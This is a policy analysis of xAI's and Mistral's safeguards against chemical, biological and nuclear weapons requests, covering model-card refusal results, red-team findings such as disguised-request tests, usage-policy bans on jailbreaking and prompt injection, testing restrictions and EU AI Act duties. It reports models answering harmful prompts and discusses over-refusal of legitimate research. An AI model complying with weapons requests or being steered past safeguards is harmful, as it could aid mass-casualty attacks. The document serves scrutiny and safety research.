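These results look very good, and an outside company, Scale AI, ran the radiological and nuclear test. The perfect scores still call for some caution. xAI did not publish the number of questions, and even if Grok refused all of 100 dangerous chemistry questions, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3%. The biology and chemistry tests also contained harmless questions, but the card does not give the share Grok refused, and a model that refused everything would also have scored 100%.

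On StrongREJECT, a public set of harmful requests, Grok 4.6 complied more than twice as often as its predecessor. The card does not explain the increase.

xAI also described its filters differently. In August 2025 it had written that they ran "across all product surfaces". A year later they were running on "some deployment surfaces", and the card does not specify which ones. This could be a real reduction or a more accurate description of what was always the case. Either way, a customer can't tell from the card whether a filter stands between Grok 4.6 and a weapons request.

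At launch, Grok 4.6 was available through the API, programming tools, office software and other companies' gateways. xAI planned to add it to the Grok website, the mobile apps and X later. The August results therefore did not apply to the consumer chatbot that LBC's reporters would have used if they had repeated their test that month.

In the card, xAI wrote that Grok 4.6 scored below its framework's safety thresholds on dangerous knowledge, "indicating limited actionable uplift for an already-trained actor". The December framework has no threshold for knowledge. It limits the share of restricted questions that a model may answer, which is a test of safeguards. The example thresholds in the February 2025 draft were for knowledge, but Grok 4.6 far exceeded them, scoring 67% on the virology test (threshold 15%) and 90% on WMDP-Bio (threshold 65%). Unless xAI has since added new thresholds,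 it seems to have confused measures of Grok's knowledge with limits on what the model will answer.

### A test with disguised requests

*Analyzing Grok 4.6 Safeguards*, by LatchBio, a company that makes software for biologists, supports xAI's claim of progress but also shows its limits. It describes a test that mixes routine biology tasks with dangerous ones disguised as ordinary research. A model that reacts only to alarming words will refuse many harmless tasks and miss many dangerous ones, so models score better if they work out what each task is for.

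Grok 4.6 had the highest combined score on LatchBio's test and was the only model to exceed 50% on both halves. According to xAI's *Biosecurity at the frontier* (2026), Grok refused 59.2% of the dangerous tasks and completed 64.8% of the routine ones. xAI also wrote in its post that Grok refused dangerous queries more reliably than any other system tested. LatchBio's article supports a narrower claim about the balance between refusing and helping. A more cautious model could refuse more of the dangerous tasks and still get a lower combined score because it also refused routine ones.

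The same model that refused 100% of dangerous biology requests in xAI's own test thus failed to refuse about two in five when the danger was hidden. The two numbers do not conflict, because they measure different things. A skilled person with bad intentions would be more likely to hide those intentions. Such tasks also require expertise to set, so they are weak evidence about the beginner that LBC was concerned with.

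LatchBio also found that nearly all of Grok's refusals came from the model itself rather than from filters, which makes the model card's vague wording about filters less worrying for this kind of task. The version LatchBio tested had much better safeguards than earlier versions of Grok 4.6. xAI can evidently change a model's safeguards substantially without changing its name, so a test result may be out of date within weeks.

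In its post, xAI also said it considers the risk of refusing legitimate biology "equally serious as the risk of aiding malicious use". Concern about refusals is reasonable for public health laboratories, which need help with real pathogens. But a refused researcher can usually try another tool, while helping a malicious user could, at worst, contribute to mass deaths.

### The usage policy of 14 August 2026

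A new version of xAI's usage policy took effect two days after the date on the Grok 4.6 card. It is much longer than the January 2025 version, mainly because its list of legal prohibitions has grown from seven to just over two dozen.

| Subject | 2 January 2025 | 14 August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Opening permission | Users may use the service "as you see fit", within conditions | Similar conditions, without "as you see fit" |
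| Weapons | No developing "bioweapons, chemical weapons, or weapons of mass destruction" | Word for word the same |
| Rest of the list on harm | Critical harm to life, unauthorised actions, destroying property | Word for word the same |
| Terrorism | Not mentioned | Ban on "pro-terrorist activities" |
| Illegal content | No general rule on content | No attempts to generate or obtain content that local law prohibits |
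| Images of real people | No pornographic likenesses | Also no undressing, deceptive impersonation or defamatory depictions |
| Attacks on the service | Only the general rule on safeguards | No jailbreaking, adversarial prompting, prompt injection or interference with safety systems |
| Exception for testers | Official red team or "official blessing" | Official red team or "official written consent" |
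| Honesty about AI use | Under the rule on guardrails | Moved to the legal prohibitions |
| Reports to outside bodies | Suspected child sexual abuse material | Same |

Other new lines cover animal cruelty, forged documents, automated decisions about people's jobs or credit, breaches of export law, and the use of Grok to build competing products.

It is therefore as unclear as it was in January 2025 whether a user who asked Grok out of curiosity how to make a nerve agent would violate the weapons clause.

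The new line on illegal content might still cover requests for weapons instructions. It prohibits attempts to "generate, access, distribute or make available" such content, and the old policy had no comparable rule about output. But the line depends on the law where the user lives, and a country that bans chemical weapons does not necessarily ban reading about them. The same question may therefore be prohibited in one country and allowed in another. xAI had already written a simpler rule for its filters in 2025, which banned producing weapons instructions.

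Many of the additions already applied to individual users. xAI's consumer terms of 10 April 2026 had their own list of prohibitions, including the lines on terrorism, competing models, automated decisions and interference with safety systems. By 27 October that list was gone, and the consumer terms simply referred users to the usage policy. xAI had moved most of its prohibitions into one document, which extended them to business customers. The move also fixed an old gap in the consumer terms, which had listed many prohibitions but left out weapons. The April list did not mention jailbreaking, adversarial prompting or prompt injection, so those bans were new for people using Grok's own site.

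Similar rules already applied to people using Grok on X. CryptoSlate's *X claims the right to share your private AI chats with everyone* reports that X's terms of service banned jailbreaking and prompt injection starting 15 January 2026.

It is still unclear whether the weapons clause covers people who use Grok on X. In the Grok 4.20 card, xAI wrote that all use of the model, including on x.com, must follow the usage policy. But the consumer terms that took effect three days later excluded Grok on X and referred its users to X's terms, as did the October version. The exclusion probably counts for more because a model card is not a contract, though the card suggests that xAI thinks the policy applies everywhere.

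xAI probably added the new rules on images because Grok was producing sexualised images of children on X in early January 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Grok Makes Sexual Images of Kids as Users Test AI Guardrails* (2026) reported the images and their apparent breach of xAI's own policy. The rewritten policy contains no comparable response to LBC's findings later that month.

### Versions between January 2025 and August 2026

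ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to companies' terms, gives some evidence about the policy's intermediate versions. Its record *User Agreement to AUP Compliance* (2026) stated that xAI had last updated the policy on 11 May 2026.

The 11 May date may not belong to a real version of the policy. ConductAtlas' *Prohibition on Unlawful Use* (2026) gives the same date for xAI's enterprise terms, a separate document. A later ConductAtlas record of the policy omits the May date and gives 12 July as the date of first capture. The May date looks like it came from ConductAtlas' own system. This isn't certain, because xAI sometimes revises both documents together, and ConductAtlas lists 14 August as the printed date of each.

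The July copy is firmer evidence because, according to ConductAtlas, it contained the ban on undressing real people, so xAI had made at least part of the rewrite by then. In *Property Destruction Use Prohibited* (2026), ConductAtlas also found that the July copy contained the line on destroying property. That line is directly below the weapons clause in both the 2025 and August 2026 policies.

No known version has a different weapons clause. xAI could have changed the clause after January 2025 and later restored it exactly, but that is unlikely because the neighbouring line was still there in July.

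xAI may also have made small edits without changing the printed dates. The policy of 14 August uses the name SpaceXSI, but the model card revised on 17 August still described SpaceXAI as a trading name of XAI LLC. ConductAtlas did not record the change to SpaceXSI in the consumer terms until 16 October, so xAI probably added the new name to the August policy later.

### The case for and against the testing restrictions

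Under the 2025 policy, testers could ask Grok dangerous questions in plain words without breaking the rule on safeguards. The new ban on "adversarial prompting" may change that. The policy doesn't define the term, but it could easily include asking a question to see whether Grok will fail. On that reading, Ekenstam, Stein-Perlman and the July 2025 tester would all have needed permission, and LBC's reporters certainly would have.

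The best argument for the new rules is that they spare xAI from having to prove what a user intends. A journalist and a murderer who try to get nerve agent instructions out of Grok may send messages that look the same. Under the weapons clause, xAI would have to argue that the user was developing a weapon, whereas the jailbreaking ban makes the attempts themselves a breach, so the company can close the account at once. The ban also covers people who refine jailbreaks and share them.

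Asking for written consent is also reasonable, because a "blessing" might be just a friendly reply on X, and the company and the tester could later disagree about what it allowed. OpenAI's *Usage policies* also prohibit "unsolicited safety testing" and circumventing safeguards.

However, almost everything the public learned about Grok's weapons failures came from people who aren't known to have had permission, and xAI's own cards had not reported these failures. Those people's work also led to improvements, such as the filters that appeared within days of the tests described in *xAI's Grok 4 has no meaningful safety guardrails* (2025). A company that decides who may test its product can turn down the testers most likely to embarrass it, and the policy sets no criteria or deadline for giving consent.

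The ban is also likely to deter universities and newspapers, whose lawyers read contracts, more than someone planning a chemical attack, who will not worry about losing a chatbot account. Klyman warned in 2024 that strictly enforcing usage policies could hinder researchers. CryptoSlate raised a related concern, citing critics who feared that X was steering cases towards friendly judges through terms that send disputes to courts in Texas. xAI's consumer terms also send disputes to Texas.

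xAI could already remove suspicious users before it banned jailbreaking, which weakens the argument for the ban. Its April 2026 terms let it close any account, without notice, if it decided that the person's use could cause harm to anyone. The new rule helps by making the grounds for removal clearer, but it adds little protection against attackers and creates a real risk for honest testers. xAI could remove most of that risk by promising not to act against people who test in good faith, report what they find privately and withhold the dangerous details, but the policy contains no such promise.

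xAI isn't known to have punished anyone for testing Grok's weapons safeguards. The harm to outside research is so far a possibility, and it depends on how the company uses the rule.

### What business customers may test and publish

Businesses used to face a broader ban. The April 2025 version of xAI's *Enterprise Customer Agreement* barred customers from using tools to "probe, scan or attempt to penetrate or benchmark" its services. Read literally, this covered even harmless comparisons of Grok with another model.

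The restrictions section of xAI's enterprise terms of 27 October 2026 no longer contains that line. It requires customers to follow the usage policy instead, so ordinary benchmarking now seems allowed, but testing Grok with jailbreaks still needs written consent.

xAI's October terms may limit what customers can publish about their tests of Grok. The terms make "performance information relating to the Services" xAI's confidential information, which customers may not disclose without approval. They also give customers ownership of Grok's answers and treat those answers as the customer's own confidential information. A business that found Grok answering weapons questions could thus argue that it was free to publish an answer, with the dangerous parts removed, but it might not be free to publish the failure rate. The terms exempt information that a customer develops independently, and a court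 might well apply that exemption to the customer's own tests, but a cautious company would ask xAI before publishing.

A business customer faces a larger financial risk than an individual. xAI limits each side's liability to a year's fees, but the limit does not protect a customer who breaches the usage policy. The 2025 agreement had a similar exception.

The October terms also require a business that builds a product on Grok to bind its own users to rules at least as protective as xAI's, including the weapons clause. xAI has no contract with those users, so it depends on the business to find and remove anyone who breaks the rules.

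### Enforcement of the weapons clause

There appears to be no published case of xAI suspending or reporting anyone under its weapons clause, and no count of such cases. xAI may have done so without disclosing it. Klyman found that developers rarely disclose how they enforce their policies, and a company might have good reasons to keep a weapons case quiet, such as a police investigation.

xAI and X have been more vocal about other content. In January 2026, X's safety team warned that people who prompted Grok to produce child sexual abuse material could face suspension and legal consequences, according to Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (2026). The usage policy still commits xAI to reporting such material, but not weapons cases.

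In its September post, xAI wrote that it monitors Grok after release to "detect and stop patterns of adversarial use" by particular users. Enforcing the clause would require this kind of work, but xAI did not say how many accounts it had flagged or closed.

Businesses can choose a version of the API with "Zero Data Retention", under which xAI deletes each exchange within an hour and keeps no logs, even for safety. xAI can still block a request as it arrives, but if the filter misses one that breaks the rules, xAI has no record to review, and the customer would have to find the breach in its own records.

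## Mistral after the Pixtral report, May 2025 to December 2026

Mistral changed its rules less than xAI did. Its weapons clause had the same wording in 2026 as in February 2025, three months before Enkrypt AI reported that the Pixtral models gave harmful answers to most of its CBRN prompts. The policy's scope matters more than its wording, because Mistral applies it only on its own platform but also offers its models in several other places.

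### The usage policy of 28 November 2025

Mistral AI's policy that took effect on 28 November 2025 still has the weapons clause under "Illegal activities", among examples of content that customers must not generate. The clause bans content related to "weapons development, military and warfare" and still does not mention CBRN weapons.

No copy from May 2025 has turned up, but the clause matches the French text of February 2025, so Enkrypt's report seems not to have changed the wording.

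Mistral drafted other parts of the policy more precisely. The line on drugs bans content that "promotes, facilitates, or provides instructions for" trafficking, and the section on self-harm also mentions instructions. The same wording in the weapons clause would have covered the answers Enkrypt reported but not a school essay about a battle. The clause instead uses the looser phrase "related to", so customers have to guess what Mistral would object to.

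Mistral also treats the two subjects of Enkrypt's report very differently. In a separate paragraph on child sexual abuse material, Mistral bans attempts to generate it and promises to report every suspected case and close the account. For weapons, Mistral says only that it "may" report illegal use, and it can choose whether to close the account. Automatic reporting would make little sense under such a broad clause, since Mistral would have to report even novelists writing about war to the police. Mistral would need a narrower rule on CBRN weapons before it could promise to report every case involving them.

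### Where the policy stops applying

The November policy has a sentence that excludes three things from its scope: products running on a customer's infrastructure, products running on a partner's infrastructure, and Mistral's open-source models. ConductAtlas quotes the same sentence from the 2026 policy in *Scope Exclusion for Non-Platform Deployments*. The position in late 2026 was roughly this:

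| Where the model runs | Usage policy applies | Rule on weapons | What Mistral can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral's own platform | Yes | The weapons clause | Requests and answers, by automated monitoring, with an exception for some API customers |
| A partner's cloud, such as Amazon Bedrock | No | No specific rule in Mistral's terms | Nothing, unless the customer includes data in a support request |
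| A customer's own servers | No | No specific rule in Mistral's additional terms | Counts of seats, pages or nodes, plus a possible yearly audit |
| A copy downloaded under Apache 2.0 | No | None in the licence | Nothing |

Under this wording, the policy does not cover half of Enkrypt's test, because Enkrypt used Pixtral-Large through Bedrock. A customer would break Mistral's policy by asking Pixtral-12B for weapons instructions on Mistral's platform, but not by asking Pixtral-Large for the same instructions on Bedrock, even though Pixtral-Large is ten times the size and probably contains more knowledge.

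It is unclear whether the policy already contained this sentence in May 2025. This probably makes no difference for Bedrock, because Mistral AI's older cloud contract already excluded the company's general terms, which included the February 2025 usage policy. The contract is undated, but it refers to separate terms for the API and Le Chat, an arrangement that seems to date from 2024.

Mistral has some good reasons for the exclusion. It cannot monitor a bank's servers, and the bank would not want it to. Adding a separate usage policy to an open-source licence such as Apache 2.0 would also leave people unsure which document applied.

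A rule can still be useful when a company cannot watch for breaches. If a newspaper or the police revealed that a customer was using a Mistral model for weapons work, a clear clause would let Mistral end the contract without arguing about what the law forbids. xAI requires businesses that build on Grok to bind their own users to similar rules, though it cannot see everything those users do. Meta puts prohibitions in the licence for its downloadable models. Mistral could add a similar rule with little effort for its cloud and business customers, because it already has contracts with them. The argument is weaker for anonymous downloads, because Mistral would rarely learn who had broken the rule.

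### The contract for partners' clouds

Mistral AI's *Partner-served deployment terms* (2026), in force from 28 May, have since replaced the older cloud contract. They prohibit customers from using the models in a way that violates the law, the terms themselves or "any of our policies".

The last phrase probably doesn't bring the weapons clause back in. The usage policy does not apply on a partner's infrastructure, so a customer there can hardly violate it. The contract also separately requires people who use Mistral's audio models to comply with the usage policy, which would be unnecessary if the general phrase already imposed the policy on everyone. Mistral's lawyers could reply that the general phrase must refer to something and that the audio passage is only for emphasis. That reading is possible, but courts tend to interpret unclear standard terms against the company that wrote them.

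Someone who tried to build a chemical weapon would break the law almost anywhere, and so would break this contract. The contract puts no limit on a customer's liability for such a breach. It is unclear whether a customer who asks for weapons instructions, gets them and does nothing further would also break the contract, because they may have broken no law. On Mistral's own platform, they would have broken the weapons clause.

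The older contract simply banned using the models to harm third parties. The list of restrictions in the 2026 terms doesn't include this ban, but Mistral can now suspend a customer whose use "could cause risk or harm" to anyone. Mistral would still need someone else to report the problem.

Mistral also promises less about filters than it used to. In the older contract, it promised "commercially reasonable efforts" to prevent offensive, inappropriate or illicit answers. In 2026, it says only that it "may" provide output filters for certain products. The older commitment was already modest, because Mistral's definition of a filter included "moderation prompts", which are only instructions that the model may fail to follow.

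Mistral's 2026 terms are clearer about testing its models, forbidding customers to bypass moderation mechanisms or to perform "any vulnerability, penetration, or similar testing". If Enkrypt repeated its Bedrock test under these terms, the testing would breach them more clearly than the weapons content it produced.

Amazon's own rules for its customers may fill part of the gap. Klyman's 2024 survey counted Amazon among the seven developers that explicitly prohibited weapons-related content. The survey does not show whether Amazon applies such a rule to other companies' models on Bedrock, or how it would detect a breach.

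### Customers' own servers and the military

Businesses can also run Mistral's models on their own machines. The supplementary terms that Mistral AI (2026) introduced for this use on 25 March require customers with a usage limit to report their number of seats, pages or nodes each quarter. Mistral may also audit customers once a year with ten business days' notice. If an audit finds unauthorised use, Mistral can charge additional fees or order the customer to destroy unauthorised copies. The reports and audits are meant to protect revenue and trade secrets, and would be unlikely to reveal that an employee had asked about nerve agents. As on partner clouds, Mistral mentions the usage policy only for audio models.

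Mistral's usage policy bans content related to "military and warfare", yet the company sells to armed forces. Asked about military customers on 28 May 2026, its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said, "Choices about deployment and usage are not our business", according to AFP's *Mistral says would not interfere if its AI is used* (2026). Defence brought in 10% to 15% of Mistral's revenue, and the company had contracts with the French, Singaporean and Luxembourg armed forces. RTÉ (2026) reported that Mensch also argued Europe needed its own AI tools because its rivals and adversaries already had them. The scope exclusion may reconcile the policy with these sales, since the policy does not bind an army that runs a model on its own servers. An officer who did the same staff work in Mistral's public chatbot would breach the policy, at least if it is read literally. Mensch accepted that Mistral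 was responsible for choosing whom it works with. That choice can be a safeguard when the customer is a defence ministry, but Mistral does not choose who downloads its open-weight models.

### The policy edits of 2026

The only substantial addition to the usage policy after November 2025 is a security clause, which ConductAtlas quotes in *Security Violations and Circumvention Prohibition*. Customers must not compromise the security of Mistral or anyone else, create malware or exploit vulnerabilities, and "shall not try to circumvent security protections and AI safety filters".

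The clause is absent from the November 2025 text. A summary by ConductAtlas (2026) of a copy captured on 29 April 2026 already mentions "security violations". ConductAtlas took the full quotation from a copy captured in June, but it recorded only minor edits between the two captures, none of them about security. Mistral must therefore have added the clause between 28 November 2025 and 29 April 2026, for reasons that are unknown.

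The clause changed little for testers, because Mistral's general terms already banned bypassing moderation and testing for vulnerabilities. Unlike xAI's policy, the clause has no exception for people with written consent. Researchers can, however, download an open-weight Mistral model and test it without breaking the usage policy, an option they don't have with Grok. Such tests show how well Mistral trained the model to refuse, but not how well the filters on Mistral's platform work.

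The other recorded edits are small. On 6 May Mistral corrected a misspelling in the page header, according to ConductAtlas' *Mistral AI Usage Policy* (2026). Another ConductAtlas record (2026) from that month quotes the weapons clause with the same wording it had in November.

A later ConductAtlas record shows that on 11 June the company replaced the name Le Chat with Vibe and directed reports of violations to a web form. Mistral had previously promised to "investigate promptly" when someone reported a violation, but it now promises to take "the necessary measures as soon as possible". This commits it to act but not to investigate first, and Mistral decides which measures are necessary.

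On 3 September Mistral added a table of contents and a choice of eight languages to the policy page, according to ConductAtlas. The records for 4 and 8 September describe only layout changes. When ConductAtlas (2026) last captured the policy, on 21 October, it was still dated 11 June. Mistral edited the policy at least six times in the year after November 2025 without making the weapons clause more specific.

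### Moderation tools and missing test results

Mistral has published little about how its models handle dangerous requests. The fullest outside account is the *Mistral Transparency Report* from Stanford's CRFM, a research centre that scores AI developers on 100 points of disclosure. The report covers Mistral Medium 3, released in May 2025, the same month as the Enkrypt report.

The centre found no published evaluation of Medium 3's risks and no threshold at which Mistral would delay or withhold a model. Mistral had not named any outside group that tested Medium 3 before release, described its refusal training, or published a list of behaviours it wanted the model to avoid. The report measures only what a company discloses, so Mistral may have done some of this work privately. But customers could not learn from Mistral how often Medium 3 would answer a chemical-weapons question.

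Mistral did disclose several tools:

- A moderation service, which is a filter that developers can connect to their own products. It runs on a version of Ministral 8B, a small Mistral model, and sorts text into nine categories, including illegal activities.
- A "safe mode" on the API, which adds cautionary instructions to a request when the customer switches it on.
- Automated monitoring of Mistral's own platform. The company does not monitor API customers for abuse if they have zero data retention.

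In its *Additional Terms*, Mistral reserves the right to monitor use by automated means. It can train its models on conversations that its monitoring flags, even for customers whose data it would otherwise exclude. This could help it correct failures that people never report. Mistral has published no figures on how many accounts it has suspended or why.

It is unclear whether these tools would have stopped the answers that Enkrypt obtained. The moderation service reads text, but the harmful instructions in Enkrypt's test were in image files, as Euronews (2025) reported. A filter that checked only the typed part of a request might have missed them. Checking the answers would have been more promising because the Pixtral models replied in text, but it would have worked only if the developer sent every answer through the service and the service recognised weapons content. Stanford's report lists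 no published result from Mistral on this subject for either Medium 3 or its safeguards.

Safe mode is probably weaker because it relies on the model to follow an extra instruction, and a customer who wants weapons content can leave it off. Mensch told AFP that Mistral's guardrails were meant to make a model behave "the way you've told it to" and avoid unreasonable actions. A model that follows instructions is useful to a company worried about its software doing something unexpected, but this offers no protection when the customer gives the dangerous instruction.

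Mistral promised to run structured and consistent stress tests throughout development to find out whether its models could produce child abuse material, and to use the results to improve training. Stanford's report mentions no similar commitment for CBRN weapons. Mistral could have adopted the same procedure for both subjects after May 2025, with specialists in chemistry and biology judging the answers about weapons.

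A disclosure score can be a poor measure of safety. The centre gave Mistral three of its points for being clear about bug bounties, how outsiders can report flaws, and legal protection for good-faith researchers. It awarded them because Mistral's terms prohibited vulnerability testing, which made it clear that the company offered none of these things.

Kumar and colleagues found that Mistral Small had a failure rate of at least 89% on CBRN requests. Mistral Small is a different model from Medium 3, so this result is no substitute for testing Medium 3 or the larger models that Mistral released later.

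### The Mistral Medium 3.5 model card

Mistral published the parameters of Medium 3.5, dated 28 April 2026, but had not published those of Medium 3. According to ConductAtlas, the licence is a modified version of MIT, a standard permissive licence, and allows people to use, change and redistribute the model within its terms.

ConductAtlas' *Prohibited Use Categories* quotes the model card as strictly prohibiting "use in the development of weapons" for Mistral's "models and products" in general. This appears to be a new rule. If Mistral wrote this, the ban would also cover downloaded copies, which the usage policy does not.

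The quotation is doubtful because it consists of fragments joined by ellipses, and the words do not appear in ConductAtlas' other descriptions of the card. When ConductAtlas (2026) compared two versions of the card, it counted only two sentences in each, and the text it shows is ordinary product information. The site's summary covers what the model can do, how to access it and what it costs. Another ConductAtlas record attributes to the card a statement that leaves safety controls to the businesses deploying the model, and this statement is also doubtful. The software that compiles these records may have taken text from another page or invented it.

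Even a genuine ban in the model card might not bind someone who downloaded the model, because their rights come from the licence, and a statement in the card does not automatically become a licence condition. But Mistral's usage policy applies to users of its API whatever the card says.

The card lists moderation among the model's features but, according to ConductAtlas, gives neither the criteria for moderation nor any measure of its accuracy. A business choosing Medium 3.5 therefore could not learn from the card what share of dangerous requests Mistral's safeguards would catch, although it could learn the price of roughly a million words. xAI's cards have many faults, but by August 2026 they gave separate refusal rates for biological, chemical, and radiological and nuclear requests.

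### Duties under the EU AI Act

European law could impose duties on Mistral that its usage policy does not. The AI Act places duties on the company that provides a general-purpose model, so they still apply when a customer uses the model through Amazon. The extent of these duties depends heavily on the model's size.

According to CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>23</sup> computing operations must meet the law's transparency and copyright requirements. Above 10<sup>25</sup> operations, the law presumes that a model poses "systemic risk", and its developer must also assess and reduce that risk. CSET puts Grok 3 above the higher threshold.

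A voluntary code of practice, published on 10 July 2025, describes how developers can comply. Its safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. The institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* says that developers covered by that chapter must assess a model before putting it on the market and monitor it afterwards.

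For weapons, the chapter goes well beyond a typical usage policy. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* describes a cycle in which a company decides in advance how much risk is acceptable, measures the risk, and adds safeguards until the risk is within that limit. CBRN weapons are one of the four risks the company must consider. The company records its general approach in a safety framework and writes a report for each model showing how it applied the framework. These are close to what Stanford's researchers could not find for Medium 3.

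Mistral signed the code, while xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, according to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a copy of a Wikipedia article on Kris Yotam's wiki. xAI may be the more committed company on weapons, even though it signed less of the code. It accepted the one chapter that deals with CBRN risk, and had at least one model large enough for that chapter to apply. Mistral's signature on the chapter has practical consequences only if one of its models counts as posing systemic risk.

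Mistral's own classification suggests that even its large models may fall below the threshold for systemic risk. *Mistral Large 3.0*, the company's page on a model released on 2 December 2025, lists the model as a "General Purpose AI Model" and does not mention systemic risk. Mistral may use the same label for every model, so the omission is not conclusive. If Large 3 is below the threshold, Mistral could publish a capable model without the weapons assessment that the code requires of its larger rivals. Outsiders would need the model's training compute to check, and Stanford's report found that Mistral had not disclosed that figure for Medium 3.

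A compute threshold is a crude measure of weapons risk. A regulator with access to the company's records can check it fairly easily, and it spares small developers from expensive tests. But a smaller model trained on well-chosen scientific texts could be better at chemistry than a larger one trained mostly on other material, and Enkrypt's results for Pixtral-12B show that a small model can readily answer dangerous requests.

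The lower-level duties do little about weapons. Mistral published a summary of the training data for Ministral 3 3B, one of its small models, and updated it on 31 July 2026, according to AIAL's outside assessment of the summary, *Ministral 3 3B* (2026). Such summaries may help authors find out whether a company used their work, but they do not show whether the model will explain how to make a nerve agent.

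Mistral had also joined the Seoul commitments of May 2024, voluntary AI safety promises that xAI made too. Stanford's report lists those commitments and Mistral's signature on the EU code, but found no disclosed risk thresholds for Medium 3. xAI published its safety framework late and left important parts vague, while Mistral does not appear to have published a comparable document.

### Safeguards after the parameters are public

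Safeguards on Mistral's own platform can't fully prevent misuse of Medium 3.5. The company could filter every request there, close the account of anyone who asked about nerve agents and notify the police, but someone with suitable hardware could still download the same model and ask again without filters or logging.

Refusal training stays with a downloaded model, but anyone who has the parameters can change them so that the model no longer refuses. Mistral also cannot recall downloaded copies, so it has to do its most important safety work before release. It can leave hazardous material out of the training data, have specialists test what the model knows, and delay publication if the results are bad. It could also offer a model only through its own platform for some months and watch how people misuse it before deciding whether to release the parameters.

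Privacy and independence are part of the case for publishing open-weight models anyway. A hospital can run one without sending patients' records to another company, and researchers can examine it without asking permission. Withholding a model may also achieve little if another developer has already published one that can provide as much information about weapons. For Medium 3.5, that argument depends on whether the model gives a would-be attacker more help than the open-weight models already available in April 2026. Mistral's model card, as ConductAtlas describes it, includes no test of this.
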